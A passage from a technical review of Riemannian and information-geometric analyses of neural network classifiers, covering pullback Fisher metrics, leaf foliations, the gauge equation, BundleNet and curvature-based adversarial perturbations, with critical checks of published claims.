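XOR is the task of deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. Tron and colleagues use it as their toy problem because its foliation can be drawn on a page. Tron and Fioresi drew the transverse leaves of XOR networks with ReLU and GeLU neurons.

A similar picture results if the probability of "exactly one" is 1/(1 + exp(40uv)), where u = x₁ − ½ and v = x₂ − ½. This probability is close to 0 at the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) of the unit square and close to 1 at the other two. The output is constant along curves of constant uv, so the kernel leaves are hyperbolas. The transverse leaves are the hyperbolas along which u² − v² is constant, and they cross the kernel leaves at right angles.

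At the centre of the square, both derivatives are zero, so the rank drops from 1 to 0 and every direction belongs to the kernel. The centre is a singular point, meaning that leaves of different dimensions occur arbitrarily close to it. The inputs with probability 0.5 form a cross there instead of a smooth curve. Tron and Fioresi's drawings show a singular point at the centre for both kinds of neuron, and the ReLU drawing also has lines along which the leaves aren't smooth.

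The centre also lies on the decision boundary. Raising both inputs by 0.1 lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.40, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount increases it to 0.60. The pullback metric is zero at this point, although arbitrarily small steps lead to either class. Moving along a kernel direction from a singular point can therefore change the prediction, so relying on the leaves requires first knowing where such points are.

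### Do the data lie on one leaf?

Grementieri and Fioresi went well beyond their theorem and claimed that all the images in a network's dataset lie on a single transverse leaf, which they named the data leaf. For MNIST's ten digits, this leaf would have nine dimensions in a 784-dimensional space. The claim is strong because the output probabilities serve as local coordinates on such a leaf, so two neighbouring images on it could not have the same output.

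Their evidence comes from a small convolutional ReLU network. They used the network after ten epochs of training because the eigenvalues of G_x shrink towards the end of training, and its rank may then no longer be constant. To cross leaves, they chose a random direction and at every step kept only its component in the kernel. The digit gradually turned into noise, but the network still assigned a high probability to the original class.

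To move along a transverse leaf, Grementieri and Fioresi took the direction toward another test image, kept only the part perpendicular to the kernel, moved a step of 0.1 and repeated. The paths they show lead from one digit to another within 5,000 steps. Some reach mirrored digits that look like the letters E and P. A path that started from a noisy image stayed noisy and hadn't reached a clean one after 10,000 steps. They concluded that each leaf has its own level of noise and that the clean images share one leaf. The result was much weaker on CIFAR-10, where the paths were hard to interpret and resembled simple blends of the two images.

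But a path like this is poor evidence for a nine-dimensional surface. Each step is straight and can jump across folds, and the procedure cannot return the path to its leaf. Even an exact path could leave a nine-dimensional surface at a fold, as in the example with three inputs.

Shi-Garrier repeated the experiment with nearly the same network and could not reproduce the result. He took 20 training images and 20 test images, computed paths between the images in each group, and measured how far each path ended from its target. These distances should have been close to zero if the images shared a leaf, but they were not, and they were no smaller for the training images than for the test images. He then tried 100 training images and looked only at pairs from the same class, in case each digit had its own leaf, but the distances were again well above zero.

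He also tested two other predictions. One was that adversarial images lie further from the leaf than ordinary ones, and the other was that the distances differ between a standard network, an adversarially trained one and one trained on a specially constructed "robust" dataset. Under attack, these networks classified 16%, 86% and 38% of test images correctly, so their robustness differed greatly. Their distances were nevertheless distributed alike. Adversarial images were closer to the leaf of their original than other clean images were. (This last comparison is less damaging than it sounds, since an altered image probably starts out closer to its original than a different digit does.)

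Shi-Garrier allowed only 200 steps per path, far fewer than Grementieri and Fioresi, but the few paths he ran for 5,000 steps still got stuck short of their targets. A path can get stuck even when a longer detour would reach the target, so these failures don't prove that the images lie on different leaves. Still, the claim that the images share a leaf rested on the success of this procedure, and the procedure failed with his network.

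Grementieri and Fioresi also suggested that adversarial changes push an image off the data leaf, and that moving a noisy image back onto the leaf might clean it. Shi-Garrier tried this on an attacked image of a 5, which the network classified as a 3 with 75% probability. The attacked image was 2.04 from the original in Euclidean distance. The closest point he could find on the original's leaf was only 1.03 from the original, but the network still classified it as a 3, with 71% probability. This is unsurprising because changes along the kernel don't affect the output to first order, so removing them mostly removes the harmless part of an attack.

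In another test, he started from an image of a 7 and followed each of the nine eigenvectors that can affect the output for 500 steps of 0.05. Only the path along the top eigenvector changed the predicted class, first to 9, then to 3 and then back to 9. Along the other eight, the image visibly changed, but the network still classified it as a 7 with high confidence.

The local theorem still holds, as does the finding that moving along a kernel leaf can turn an image into noise without changing the prediction. But there isn't good evidence that the data lie on a single leaf.

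### Where does the rank change?

Frobenius's theorem requires a constant rank, which Grementieri and Fioresi assumed. Tron and Fioresi instead proved that, in networks made of linear layers, ReLU or other piecewise-linear functions, and a final softmax, the points where the rank changes lie in a closed set of measure zero.

In the proof, the Jacobian of the probabilities is the product of G_p, the softmax part of the metric, and the Jacobian of the logits. Softmax never gives a probability of zero, so G_p always has rank C − 1. Any change of rank must therefore come from the Jacobian of the logits, which changes only when a neuron switches on or off. A neuron switches where its input is zero, and these points form pieces of hyperplanes. A neuron's input could also be zero throughout a region, but only through an exact coincidence among the learned parameters. Tron and Fioresi set this case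 aside because it has probability zero after training.

The theorem shows only that the borders between regions of different rank are thin. A region of low rank can still be large, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the rank is almost always C − 1. For example, a network with the logits max(0, x₁) and 0 has rank 1 where x₁ is positive, but rank 0 on the entire half-plane where x₁ is negative.

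In the thesis *The geometry of neural networks* (2025), Tron proves that for the usual architectures, the points where the rank changes or smoothness fails form a nowhere dense set. This means that every ball of inputs, however small, contains a smaller ball free of such points. A nowhere dense set can still have positive volume, but for ReLU networks the set of these points has measure zero.

Tron found that the computed rank varied a lot among 100 MNIST images, probably because some eigenvalues are too small to distinguish numerically from zero. Tron and Fioresi trained a ReLU network to 98% accuracy on MNIST and computed the eigenvalues at 10,000 points from each of six collections. They then retrained only the last layer on each of the other image collections to see how well the network's learned features carried over.

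| Images | Median top eigenvalue | Median ninth eigenvalue | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.0008 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 98% |
| Letters | 1.2 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 80% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 3.7 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 81% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 2.2 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 in small, grey form | 4.7 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 33% |
| Random noise | 15 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | – |

The eigenvalues are by far the smallest on the kind of data the network was trained on and the largest on noise. A network with random weights didn't show this pattern, so it must come from training. Tron and Fioresi propose using the eigenvalues as a distance between datasets. Ranking the datasets by the ninth eigenvalue gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy after retraining, with letters and clothes swapped.

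They call this a proof of concept and say the results are not quantitatively conclusive, which seems right. Five collections and one network are too few to establish a distance. The collections also differ in how hard they are to classify. A network would probably have low accuracy on small grey photographs even if its features suited them well.

Tron and Fioresi also take the small eigenvalues as a sign that the data lie near singular points. Their own theorem suggests a simpler explanation, because the metric is tiny wherever the network is almost certain, even far from where any neuron switches on or off. The table may mostly show that the network is more confident on the kind of images it was trained on, which can be seen directly from its output probabilities.

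The shape of kernel leaves may contain even less information about the training data. Shi-Garrier trained a small recurrent network to predict the next value of a time series from the last three, and left a gap in the training data. The network output a mean and a standard deviation from these three inputs, so its kernel leaves were curves that he could draw. The average relative error was 0.21% on new series like those in the training data and 15.64% on series that started in the gap, but the leaves in the gap looked no different from the rest. Some leaves looked chaotic, and he could not tell whether the network or the numerical method caused this.

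### Tracing inputs that share an output

Alessandro Benfenati and Alessio Marta developed a practical method for following kernel leaves, which they call equivalence classes. They start from the Euclidean metric on the output instead of the Fisher metric. For a softmax classifier, this gives the same leaves, because a step has zero length under either metric exactly when no probability changes to first order. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations (2022)* describes the equivalence class of an input as the union of all the zero-length curves through it.

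The theory assumes smooth layers and weight matrices of full rank. Benfenati and Marta (2021), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II*, point out that this excludes ReLU and mention softplus, ln(1 + exp(t)), as a smooth substitute. These assumptions don't ensure that the kernel has the same dimension everywhere, although the paper states that they do. For example, the one-input network softplus(x) + softplus(−x) has full-rank weights, but its derivative is zero only at x = 0. As with the XOR square, one has to rule out such points separately.

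The SiMEC algorithm computes the pullback metric at the current input, finds an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, takes a short step along it and repeats from the new point. Software may return an eigenvector pointing either way, which could make the path turn back on itself, so for one-dimensional leaves the algorithm compares each new direction with the last and flips it if necessary. A companion algorithm, SiMExp, steps along eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues to move from one equivalence class to another.

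Each step is straight but the leaf usually curves, so errors build up. One of Benfenati and Marta's examples uses the metric given by the function y + x²/2, whose leaves are parabolas. The kernel direction at (x, y) is (1, −x). A step of h times this vector raises the output by exactly h²/2 from any starting point, so the errors add up and never cancel. Moving one unit in x with h = 0.1 takes ten steps and raises the output by 0.05. With h = 0.01, it takes a hundred steps and raises the output by 0.005. Running the network at the final point easily detects the drift, but it checks only that point.

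The path can also leave the range of possible inputs, for example by making a pixel brighter than white. Benfenati and Marta suggest either stopping there or moving the point back to the nearest permitted input, but they show that moving it back can make the path follow the true leaf poorly.

Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024) applied the method to transformers in *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*. A user chooses which tokens or image patches may change. The algorithm then varies their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them at the start of the network, while holding the others fixed. They demonstrated this on an image transformer that classifies digits and on two versions of the language model BERT, one that detects hate speech and one that fills in missing words.

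With text, almost no point on a leaf in the embedding space corresponds to a token. Replacing a point with the nearest token generally moves it off the leaf, so the resulting sentence may well get a different output.

The default step size can also be very large where the network is confident. Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues recommend small steps for reliability, but their default is 1/√λ₁, where λ₁ is the top eigenvalue of their pullback metric. At a typical MNIST image in Tron and Fioresi's network, this rule would give a step of at least 35, longer than the diagonal of the cube of possible images, which is 28. Following a leaf there would require capping the step.

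They also compute every eigenvector at each step, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of inputs. Grementieri and Fioresi's method for staying in the kernel needs only the C gradients, one per class, so it takes much less computation for classifiers with few classes.

### How much does a constant output guarantee?

The output is mathematically guaranteed to stay constant along a kernel leaf, at any distance from the starting image, even where it should change. Grementieri and Fioresi's network still recognised a digit in images that had become noise. A runway classifier would be dangerous if its output stayed at "nothing" when a person appeared in the picture. Tracing a leaf helps find such cases because it shows changes that should affect the output but don't.

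A leaf's high dimension gives very little protection against perturbations. A leaf of the Airbus classifier can have 50,173 dimensions and still have no volume in a 50,176-dimensional space, just as a parallel on the globe has length but no area. Random noise added to every pixel will therefore almost surely move the image off its leaf.

A leaf can also run very close to another class. In the earlier network with two inputs and the logits 10x₁ and 0, the line x₁ = 0.00004 is a kernel leaf. The first class has a probability of about 0.5001 everywhere on this line, but decreasing x₁ by just over 0.00004 changes the prediction.

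One can cover a region with volume by allowing the output to vary a little. Benfenati and Marta give the example of a binary classifier that outputs 0.92 at some input. They can map the connected region around this input where the output stays between 0.90 and 0.94 by alternating between their two algorithms. This method handles networks with two inputs and one output, and it builds the region from a finite number of approximate curves. Proving that the output also stays within these limits between the curves would require a bound on how fast it can change, such as a Lipschitz constant.

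## What do pullback bundles add to the metric?

The pullback Fisher metric measures how far a small input step moves the output, but not in which direction, so it doesn't show which classes gain or lose probability.

A pullback bundle keeps the direction of an output change. The Airbus classifier's output is a point inside a tetrahedron. A small change from that point is a list of four numbers that add up to zero, and all such lists form a three-dimensional vector space. The pullback bundle attaches to each image the space of changes at that image's output. Each point of the bundle is therefore a pair, an image and an output change, so the bundle has 50,176 + 3 dimensions, 50,176 for the image and 3 for the change.

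The pullback bundle stores each output change with its own input, which keeps the changes separate when two inputs share an output. For example, the function x² gives 1 for both 1 and −1, but a small step to the right raises the output at 1 and lowers it at −1. Recording them at the output would put two opposite changes at the same point.

### The derivative as a map between bundles

In *Pullback Bundles and the Geometry of Learning*, Puechmorel treats a trained network as a smooth map N from an n-dimensional input space to an m-dimensional output space. (This again excludes ReLU networks, though smooth ones can approximate them.) The input steps form a bundle too, the tangent bundle, whose points are pairs (x, v) of an input and a step. The network's derivative dN sends

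(x, v) to (x, dN v).

The map (x, v) ↦ (x, dN_x v) keeps x fixed and is linear in v, so it is a bundle map. In coordinates, dN is the Jacobian of N, so the backward passes used to compute the metric also give the bundle map.

Puechmorel recalls a classical theorem that any rule linearly turning vectors attached to x into vectors attached to N(x) factors through the pullback bundle in exactly one way. The theorem holds for every smooth map, so it gives no information about neural networks in particular.

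The next result requires the rank to be the same number r at every input. The bundle of input steps then splits into the kernel, which has n − r dimensions, and a complementary space F, which has r. The bundle of output changes splits into r dimensions that the network can produce and m − r that it can't. The derivative maps F one-to-one onto the changes that the network can produce.

An encoder turns many numbers into few. In Puechmorel's sense it can also produce every output change, so r = m. The Airbus classifier is an encoder wherever its rank is 3. A decoder turns few numbers into many. For example, a network might draw the 128-pixel runway image from the aircraft's sideways position and heading, so that n = 2 and m = 128. If this decoder is an embedding, it has no kernel, and 126 dimensions of output change are out of its reach. (The paper prints this number as n − m, which would be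 negative.)

### The tensor Θ

A metric gives a product of two vectors as well as lengths, as the dot product does in Euclidean geometry. Let h be the input metric and g̃ the pullback Fisher metric. Puechmorel defines Θ as the linear map on input steps for which

h(ΘX, Y) = g̃(X, Y)

for all steps X and Y. If H is the matrix of h, this means Θ = H⁻¹G_x. The top eigenvalue and eigenvector of Θ again describe the worst small step, but with its size measured by the input metric.

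With a Euclidean input metric, H is the identity matrix and Θ equals G_x, so for ordinary images Θ adds nothing to the pullback Fisher metric. It does add something when the inputs lie on a curved space.

Suppose a two-class network takes a position on the globe, measured in radians, and the difference between its logits is 3 × latitude + 2 × longitude + b. At a point where p = 0.9, G_x is 0.09 × [9, 6; 6, 4]. Treating the coordinates as flat gives a top eigenvalue of 1.17 along (3, 2). But at 60° north, a radian of longitude is only half as long as a radian of latitude, so H = [1, 0; 0, 0.25] and

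Θ = 0.09 × [9, 6; 24, 16],

whose top eigenvalue is 2.25, along (3, 8). On the ground, this direction goes 4 units east for every 3 north, while the flat calculation gives 1 east for every 3 north. For the same distance travelled, the flat calculation's step has a squared Fisher length about a third smaller than the true worst step.

The variables that determine an ordinary image can also form a curved space. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) considers variables such as an object's orientation and position. A small change in these variables changes the image, which in turn changes the activity in a hidden layer, and the paper pulls a metric on that activity back to the variables. For a runway camera, the variables could be sideways position and heading. The metric would then give the network's sensitivity per metre and per degree,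 which an engineer could compare with a requirement much more easily than sensitivity per pixel.

On a closed curved space such as a sphere, the encoder's splitting can hold only on parts of the space. The probability of any class must reach a maximum somewhere on the sphere, and its derivative there is zero in every direction. The rank at that point is therefore less than m, so no smooth classifier is an encoder on the whole sphere.

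Θ encodes the length of the output change but not its direction, so Puechmorel's remark that it encodes all the relevant information about the derivative is true only of lengths. Nobody could tell from Θ alone whether the worst step makes a person disappear from the output. The bundle map does contain the direction, but so does the Jacobian, which engineers have to compute anyway.

The metric can be pulled back to any layer, not just the input. If A is the Jacobian of one layer and G is the metric after that layer, the metric before it is AᵀGA. Wang and colleagues apply this recursion to transformers and note that mild distortions multiply from layer to layer. If each of twelve layers stretches a vector by a factor of 1.2, its length grows about ninefold and its squared length about eightyfold.

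### The gauge equation

Θ generally changes from one input to the next. Puechmorel looks for a condition that would make its behaviour simple, which requires a way to compare steps at different inputs. A connection ∇ provides this by defining the rate ∇_Z X at which a vector field X changes along Z. Parallel transport moves a vector along a path so that this rate stays zero, which in Euclidean geometry means keeping the vector's components the same.

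Each connection ∇ has a dual ∇* with respect to the input metric h. If one transports X by ∇ and Y by ∇*, the product h(X, Y) stays the same. The gauge equation is

∇*_Z(ΘX) = Θ(∇_Z X).

The dual connection ∇* is on the left side of the equation, where it acts on ΘX, and the original connection ∇ is on the right. Milijević and Yapu (2026), in *Gauge-compatible tensors on statistical manifolds*, put them on opposite sides, but this only swaps the names, because ∇ is also the dual of ∇*. They prove that transporting a vector by the connection on the right and then applying Θ gives the same vector as applying Θ first and then transporting by the connection on the left.

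Puechmorel proves that if the gauge equation holds, transport by ∇ preserves the pullback Fisher metric. He also claims that the eigenvalues of Θ are constant. If the top eigenvalue λ were the same everywhere, computing it at one image would be enough to bound the output change at any distance, because the Fisher–Rao distance between two outputs could not exceed √λ times the distance between the inputs.

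The logistic network is a counterexample to the claim. The top eigenvalue of its Fisher metric is 25p(1 − p), which is 6.25 at the decision boundary and 2.25 where p = 0.9. We can choose ∇ so that transport preserves the Fisher length of every step along (3, 4) and leaves steps along (4, −3) unchanged. Moving a unit step along (3, 4) from the boundary to p = 0.9 then multiplies its Euclidean length by √(6.25/2.25) = 5/3. The dual connection must multiply that length by 3/5 to preserve Euclidean inner products.

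Now compare the two sides:

- transport by ∇, then apply Θ: 2.25 × 5/3 = 3.75
- apply Θ, then transport by ∇*: 6.25 × 3/5 = 3.75

They agree, and the same calculation works between any two other points, so the gauge equation holds. But the eigenvalue fell from 6.25 to 2.25.

The argument fails because ∇ transports the eigenvector X while ∇* transports ΘX, and the two vectors' lengths can change by different amounts. It would work if ∇ were its own dual. Such a connection is a metric connection (*On warped product on information geometry*, 2024), so transport preserves lengths under the input metric.

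Relying on the false claim could be dangerous. From p = 0.9, the boundary is 0.44 away. A constant eigenvalue of 2.25 would limit the change in the output over that distance to a Fisher–Rao distance of 0.66, but the actual change is 0.93. No two-class softmax network that accepts all real inputs can have a constant eigenvalue above zero. If it did, following the gradient would move the output at a constant Fisher speed. The two classes' points of complete certainty are a Fisher–Rao distance of π apart, so the network would reach certainty after a finite distance, which softmax never does.

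Without that claim, none of Puechmorel's propositions limits how much the output can change over a finite distance. They describe which steps matter at each input and how these steps correspond to output changes.

Later papers on the gauge equation prove weaker consequences. Nguiffo Boyom and Puechmorel (2024), in *The Gauge Equation in Statistical Manifolds*, show that a solution Θ has constant rank but do not claim that its eigenvalues are constant. But Puechmorel's results on splitting already assume constant rank. For his version of the equation, constant rank also guarantees a solution, because one can choose a ∇ that preserves the Fisher lengths of steps perpendicular to the kernel and keeps kernel steps in the kernel. A solution therefore exists exactly when the rank is constant, so finding one adds no information about the network beyond that.

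The 2024 paper makes the equation stricter by requiring both connections to be torsion-free, which roughly means that small parallelograms built by transport close up. For a symmetric Θ, the directions perpendicular to the kernel must then join into leaves. Tron and Fioresi found that this fails in their GeLU and sigmoid networks, so the strict equation can't hold near the points they tested. ReLU networks pass this test within each region, but the theory assumes smoothness.

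Closed spaces cause difficulties here too. Nguiffo Boyom and Puechmorel give the example of the three-dimensional sphere, where every solution of the strict equation is either zero or invertible. Engineers often describe an aircraft's orientation with a unit quaternion, which is a point on this sphere. A network that sorts orientations into two classes has rank at most 1, so its Θ is never invertible. The equation therefore has no solution unless the network ignores its input.

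Milijević and Yapu obtain a full local splitting, in which the space, its metric and both connections separate into independent parts. They have to assume, though, that Θ doesn't change under the input metric's standard connection, and that Θ's kernel and image are perpendicular and together span all directions. The first assumption makes the eigenvalues constant, which rules out even the logistic network. Their paper builds on a 2025 paper by Milijević and Puechmorel, and both, like the 2024 paper, are pure geometry. Puechmorel had announced a companion paper with computational procedures and real case studies, but this line of work has moved towards cohomology and submanifolds instead.

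### Bringing in the weights

Everything so far holds the weights fixed. Researchers usually study the weights by holding the inputs fixed instead and pulling the Fisher metric back to the weights. *Riemannian Laplace Approximation with the Fisher Metric* (2023) does this for each training input and adds up the results. According to the paper, the sum may not be a pullback metric in the strict sense, because different weights can give the same outputs.

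Puechmorel proposes a different construction for networks whose layers are curved spaces. An ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, so its weights form a covector, a linear rule that turns a vector into a number. One can't multiply and add points on a curved space this way, so the neuron needs a reference point. It takes the geodesic from the reference point to the input, treats the geodesic's direction and length as a vector, and applies the covector to that vector.

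With compass headings, for example, if the reference point is 359° and the input is 1°, the geodesic is 2° clockwise. Multiplying by the neuron's weight of 0.5 per degree gives 1. Subtracting the raw numbers would give −358° and a result of −179.

Such a neuron's parameters consist of a vector and a covector. The generalised tangent bundle attaches both to every point of a space, and pulling it back through the network gives the generalised pullback bundle. For the Airbus classifier, each image would then have three dimensions of output changes and three of covectors. Covectors at the output have a natural use even in ordinary networks, because the gradient of the training loss with respect to the output is a covector that maps each small output change to a change in the loss.

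The covectors at the output don't describe the weights of earlier layers, so including those weights requires a separate pullback to each layer. Puechmorel writes that most of the earlier derivations carry over and calls the result a "general, yet tractable framework" for explainable AI. He gives no theorem about how changing the weights affects predictions, and his experiment doesn't use the generalised bundle, so its value for explanation remains a conjecture.

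### Badly drawn digits

The experiment uses MNIST and a small network with two convolutional layers, a pooling layer, two linear layers and a softmax. Sigmoid activations keep the network smooth. The input metric is Euclidean. With ten classes, the space of output changes at each image has nine dimensions.

Puechmorel computed Θ by singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the directions that a matrix stretches most. He measured how complicated the network's decision is near an image by the rate at which the leading singular vector rotates. Among 1,000 images, the outliers were poorly drawn digits. The two with the highest rates were a 9 with a vertical final stroke, which a person would still recognise easily, and a 7 that a person could mistake for a 1.

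The result is plausible, but Puechmorel judged it by eye. The paper doesn't report how many outliers there were, how often the network misclassified them, or how many badly drawn digits had low rates. It also includes no comparison with simpler warning signs, such as the network's own probabilities, which might well have picked out the same 7.

Two of the earlier toy networks illustrate what the rotation rate measures. In the logistic network, the most sensitive direction is (3, 4) everywhere, so the rate is zero even on the decision boundary, where the smallest push can change the answer. In the XOR network, the direction turns quickly near the centre of the square. At a distance of 0.1 from the centre, moving 0.01 around the centre turns the direction by about 6°, while the same move at a corner turns it by less than 1°. The rate therefore depends on how sharply the network's decision bends,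 and an image right next to a flat boundary can have a low rate.

The rate can also jump where the two largest singular values are almost equal, because a tiny change in the image can swap which vector comes first. The leading vector then turns by 90° although Θ has hardly changed. A test of the indicator would need to separate these swaps from real rotation.

### Modelling all inputs that share an output

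*Bundle Networks* (Courts and Kvinge, 2021) uses bundles differently, to train a network that can generate inputs with any chosen output. The set of all inputs with a given output is called its fibre. For example, a materials scientist may want to know every way of processing a metal that gives a certain strength, to choose the most convenient one.

Puechmorel attaches a vector space of output changes to each input, whereas Courts and Kvinge attach a set of inputs, which may be curved, to each output. A fibre bundle looks locally like a product of the outputs and one standard fibre, but it need not be a product as a whole. A Möbius band, for example, looks like a circle times a line segment near any point, but its twist prevents the whole band from being such a product.

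A Bundle Network, or BundleNet, copies this local structure:

1. A clustering algorithm divides the outputs into neighbourhoods.
2. An invertible network, adjusted to each neighbourhood, learns to split an input x into its output y and a code z for everything else about x.
3. To sample a fibre, the user fixes y, draws random codes z and runs the network backwards.

Courts and Kvinge tested this on two artificial surfaces, a torus and a Möbius band, and on two small collections of measurements. One contains 11 measured properties of wines, with their quality and colour as the output. The other relates the noise of an airfoil to five inputs. They compared BundleNet with a conditional GAN, which learns to generate inputs for a given output by trying to fool a second network. They also built a "local" version of the GAN that received the same neighbourhoods as BundleNet. For 15 outputs per dataset,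 they measured how far the generated points would have to move on average to match the real fibre:

| Data | BundleNet | Conditional GAN | Local conditional GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus | 0.25 | 8.00 | 0.45 |
| Möbius band | 0.28 | 9.86 | 8.23 |
| Wine quality | 1.92 | 3.67 | 2.93 |
| Airfoil noise | 3.12 | 3.56 | 3.08 |

BundleNet is clearly best on the first three, and the small difference on airfoil noise is within the margin of error. The local GAN also scores well on most of the data, which suggests that dividing the outputs into neighbourhoods accounts for part of the improvement.

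Courts and Kvinge caution against expecting the fibres of a real task to form an exact fibre bundle, in which all fibres have the same shape. They therefore tested BundleNet on a torus whose circular fibres shrink to a point and grow back. BundleNet still reproduced the torus fairly well, except near that point, where the local GAN also had trouble.

BundleNet has two larger limitations for safety work. It learns the fibres of the data, so its samples describe the task rather than another network that an engineer wants to check. The engineer could train it on that network's outputs instead, but a generated input would only probably have the requested output, and the samples could miss a dangerous part of the fibre. BundleNet also trains slowly and, in its 2021 form, was not well suited to images, which a runway classifier takes as input.

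A successor, *Fiber Bundle Morphisms as a Framework for Modeling Many-to-Many Maps* (2022), extends the idea to tasks where one input can also have several valid outputs. It uses bundle maps, as Puechmorel does, but only to guide the design of the network and its training.

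## Does the curvature of the input space affect robustness?

The most sensitive direction at an image depends only on derivatives at that image, and it may differ a short distance away. A straight step can then leave the prediction unchanged when a bent path of the same length would change it.

The curvature of a path is the angle it turns per unit of length. In the earlier logistic network, a path that follows the most sensitive direction is straight, so its curvature is zero. In the earlier XOR network, such a path bends sharply near the centre of the square. At the point 0.1 to the right of the centre, its curvature is 10 radians per unit of length.

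Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022), in *Adversarial attacks on neural networks through canonical Riemannian foliations*, which the journal Machine Learning published in 2024, tested whether following the turn makes a perturbation more effective. Ideally, they would find the input that lies furthest from the original in the pullback metric while staying within a Euclidean distance ε. That would mean solving a differential equation for each candidate geodesic, which takes far too much computation, so they approximate the geodesic by two straight steps:

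1. Move 0.6ε along the top eigenvector of G_x, in whichever direction lowers the probability of the predicted class more.
2. Compute the metric again at the new point.
3. Move the remaining 0.4ε along the new top eigenvector, without turning back.

They compare this with a single step of length ε along the original eigenvector, which is the method of Zhao and colleagues. Both paths have the same length, but a bent path ends closer to its start, so the comparison slightly favours the single step.

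In the XOR network, two steps can change a prediction that a single step does not. At the point (0.55, 0.54), the probability of "exactly one" is 0.48. A single step of length 0.1 ends on the other side of the centre, at (0.49, 0.46), where the probability is 0.495. The prediction is unchanged because the straight line enters the other class and leaves it again. The two-step path goes to (0.51, 0.49), turns by 67° and ends at (0.53, 0.46), where the probability is 0.513 and the prediction has changed.

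However, the midpoint of this path is already just across the boundary, so a single step of 0.06 would also have changed the prediction. Trying several step lengths along the original line would have found the change without recomputing the metric.

Tron and colleagues trained an XOR network with 8 hidden neurons, perturbed 5,000 random inputs and measured the fooling rate, the share of inputs whose predicted class changes. The second step raised this rate by at most about half a point over the whole square, and by at most almost one point in the central part between 0.4 and 0.6, where the curvature is highest. If these are percentage points, they amount to about 25 and 50 of the 5,000 inputs.

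The larger gain near the centre fits the idea that curvature matters, but points there are also close to the decision boundary, where a long straight step easily overshoots. Tron and colleagues found that both methods' fooling rates collapsed in this region once the length exceeded about 0.1. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the turn from that of a badly chosen length.

### The curvature term

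Tron and colleagues also derive a formula that is meant to show how curvature enters. It uses normal coordinates, which label each point near x by the direction and length of the geodesic that leads there from x. In these coordinates, the metric at x is the identity matrix and doesn't change to first order. After a step v, its entries are

g_mn(x + v) = δ_mn + ⅓ Σ R_mkln vᵏvˡ + smaller terms,

where δ_mn is 1 if m = n and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over k and l. R is the Riemann curvature tensor, which describes the curvature that someone could detect by measuring lengths within the space itself. On a surface, this is a single number K at each point, equal to 1/r² for a sphere of radius r. The formula then multiplies the squared length of any step perpendicular to v by 1 − K|v|²/3.

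A sheet of paper rolled into a tube still has K = 0, because rolling it does not change lengths along the paper. So R can be zero even where a surface bends in the space around it.

The derivation needs a metric that gives every direction a positive length, but the pullback metric gives kernel directions zero length. The usual geodesic equation uses the inverse of the metric's matrix, which doesn't exist here. Shortest paths aren't unique either, since a detour along a kernel leaf adds no length. Tron and colleagues put zeros in the kernel part of the matrix and keep the expansion for the other directions. This requires constant rank because, as they point out, no torsion-free connection can preserve the metric where the dimension of the kernel changes.

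Where the rank is constant, treating each kernel leaf as a single point makes the expansion rigorous. But if the rank is also at its maximum of C − 1, the curvature is the same for every network with C classes. In the pullback metric, lengths on a small surface that crosses the leaves equal the corresponding lengths in the output space. Under the Fisher metric, the output space is part of a sphere of radius 2, so K is 1/4 for three or more classes, whether the network is robust or fragile. With two classes, the surface is a curve, and R is zero.

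The curvature term can't change the most sensitive direction either. The term vanishes along v because of the symmetries of R, and with K = 1/4 it shortens all directions perpendicular to v. If v is the most sensitive direction at x, the formula therefore predicts that it will also be the most sensitive at x + v, so the second step would continue in the same direction as the first.

The turn comes from a larger effect that the derivation leaves out. Tron and colleagues convert normal coordinates back to pixels with the matrix at x, but this matrix changes to first order between x and x + v. In the logistic network, for example, R is zero, so the formula predicts that the top eigenvalue will still be 2.25 after a step of 0.1 from p = 0.9 towards the boundary, but it rises to 3.27.

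This doesn't affect the experiments, because the two-step method recomputes the metric instead of using the formula. But it means that a gain in the experiments is not evidence about R. The curvature that Tron and colleagues plot for the XOR network is extrinsic, meaning it describes how the transverse leaves bend in the Euclidean input space. Extrinsic curvature does differ between networks, so it is the better candidate for a link with robustness.

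### Results on images

For MNIST, Tron and colleagues used a network with two convolutional and two linear layers. They also ran AutoAttack, a standard robustness test by Croce and Hein that combines four attacks, some of which take about 100 iterations. These are the fooling rates on the 10,000 test images for the version with ReLU neurons:

| Euclidean size | One step | Two steps | AutoAttack |
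|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.8% | 9.3% | 9.0% |
| 1.0 | 30.9% | 34.9% | 38.6% |
| 1.5 | 61.4% | 66.6% | 71.6% |
| 2.0 | 82.0% | 86.2% | 90.9% |
| 3.0 | 97.0% | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 4.0 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

A perturbation of size 1.5 is small. It would change each of the 784 pixels by about 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, if it were spread evenly over them.

Tron and colleagues report that the benefit of the second step depends on the size of the perturbation. For small perturbations, the straight step is accurate enough and the second step adds little. The second step helps most for medium perturbations, with a peak gain of 5.2 percentage points at size 1.5. For large perturbations, they argue, the approximation breaks down because the space is too nonlinear.

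The table suggests a simpler reason for the shrinking gain. At size 4, a single step already changes the prediction for 99.6% of the images, so few are left for the second step to change. Among the images that keep their predicted class after one step, the second step changes a larger fraction as the size grows. It reduces their share by about 13% at size 1.5, from 38.6% to 33.4%, and by half at size 3. At size 4, it reduces their number from 40 to 10. So there's no sign up to size 4 that the correction stops working.

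Tron's defence slides give the length of the final step as 0.8ε instead of 0.4ε. Two steps in nearly the same direction could then move the image by up to 1.4ε, which would make the comparison unfair. The published gains are much too small for this to have happened. At size 1, the two-step method fooled the network on 34.9% of images, while a single step of 1.5 fooled it on 61.4%, so a step of 1.4 would probably have fooled it on well over 50%.

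The second step has a similarly modest effect on CIFAR-10. The gain over a single step peaks at 5.3 points, at size 0.5, and is still 2.1 points at size 1.8.

### Comparison with AutoAttack

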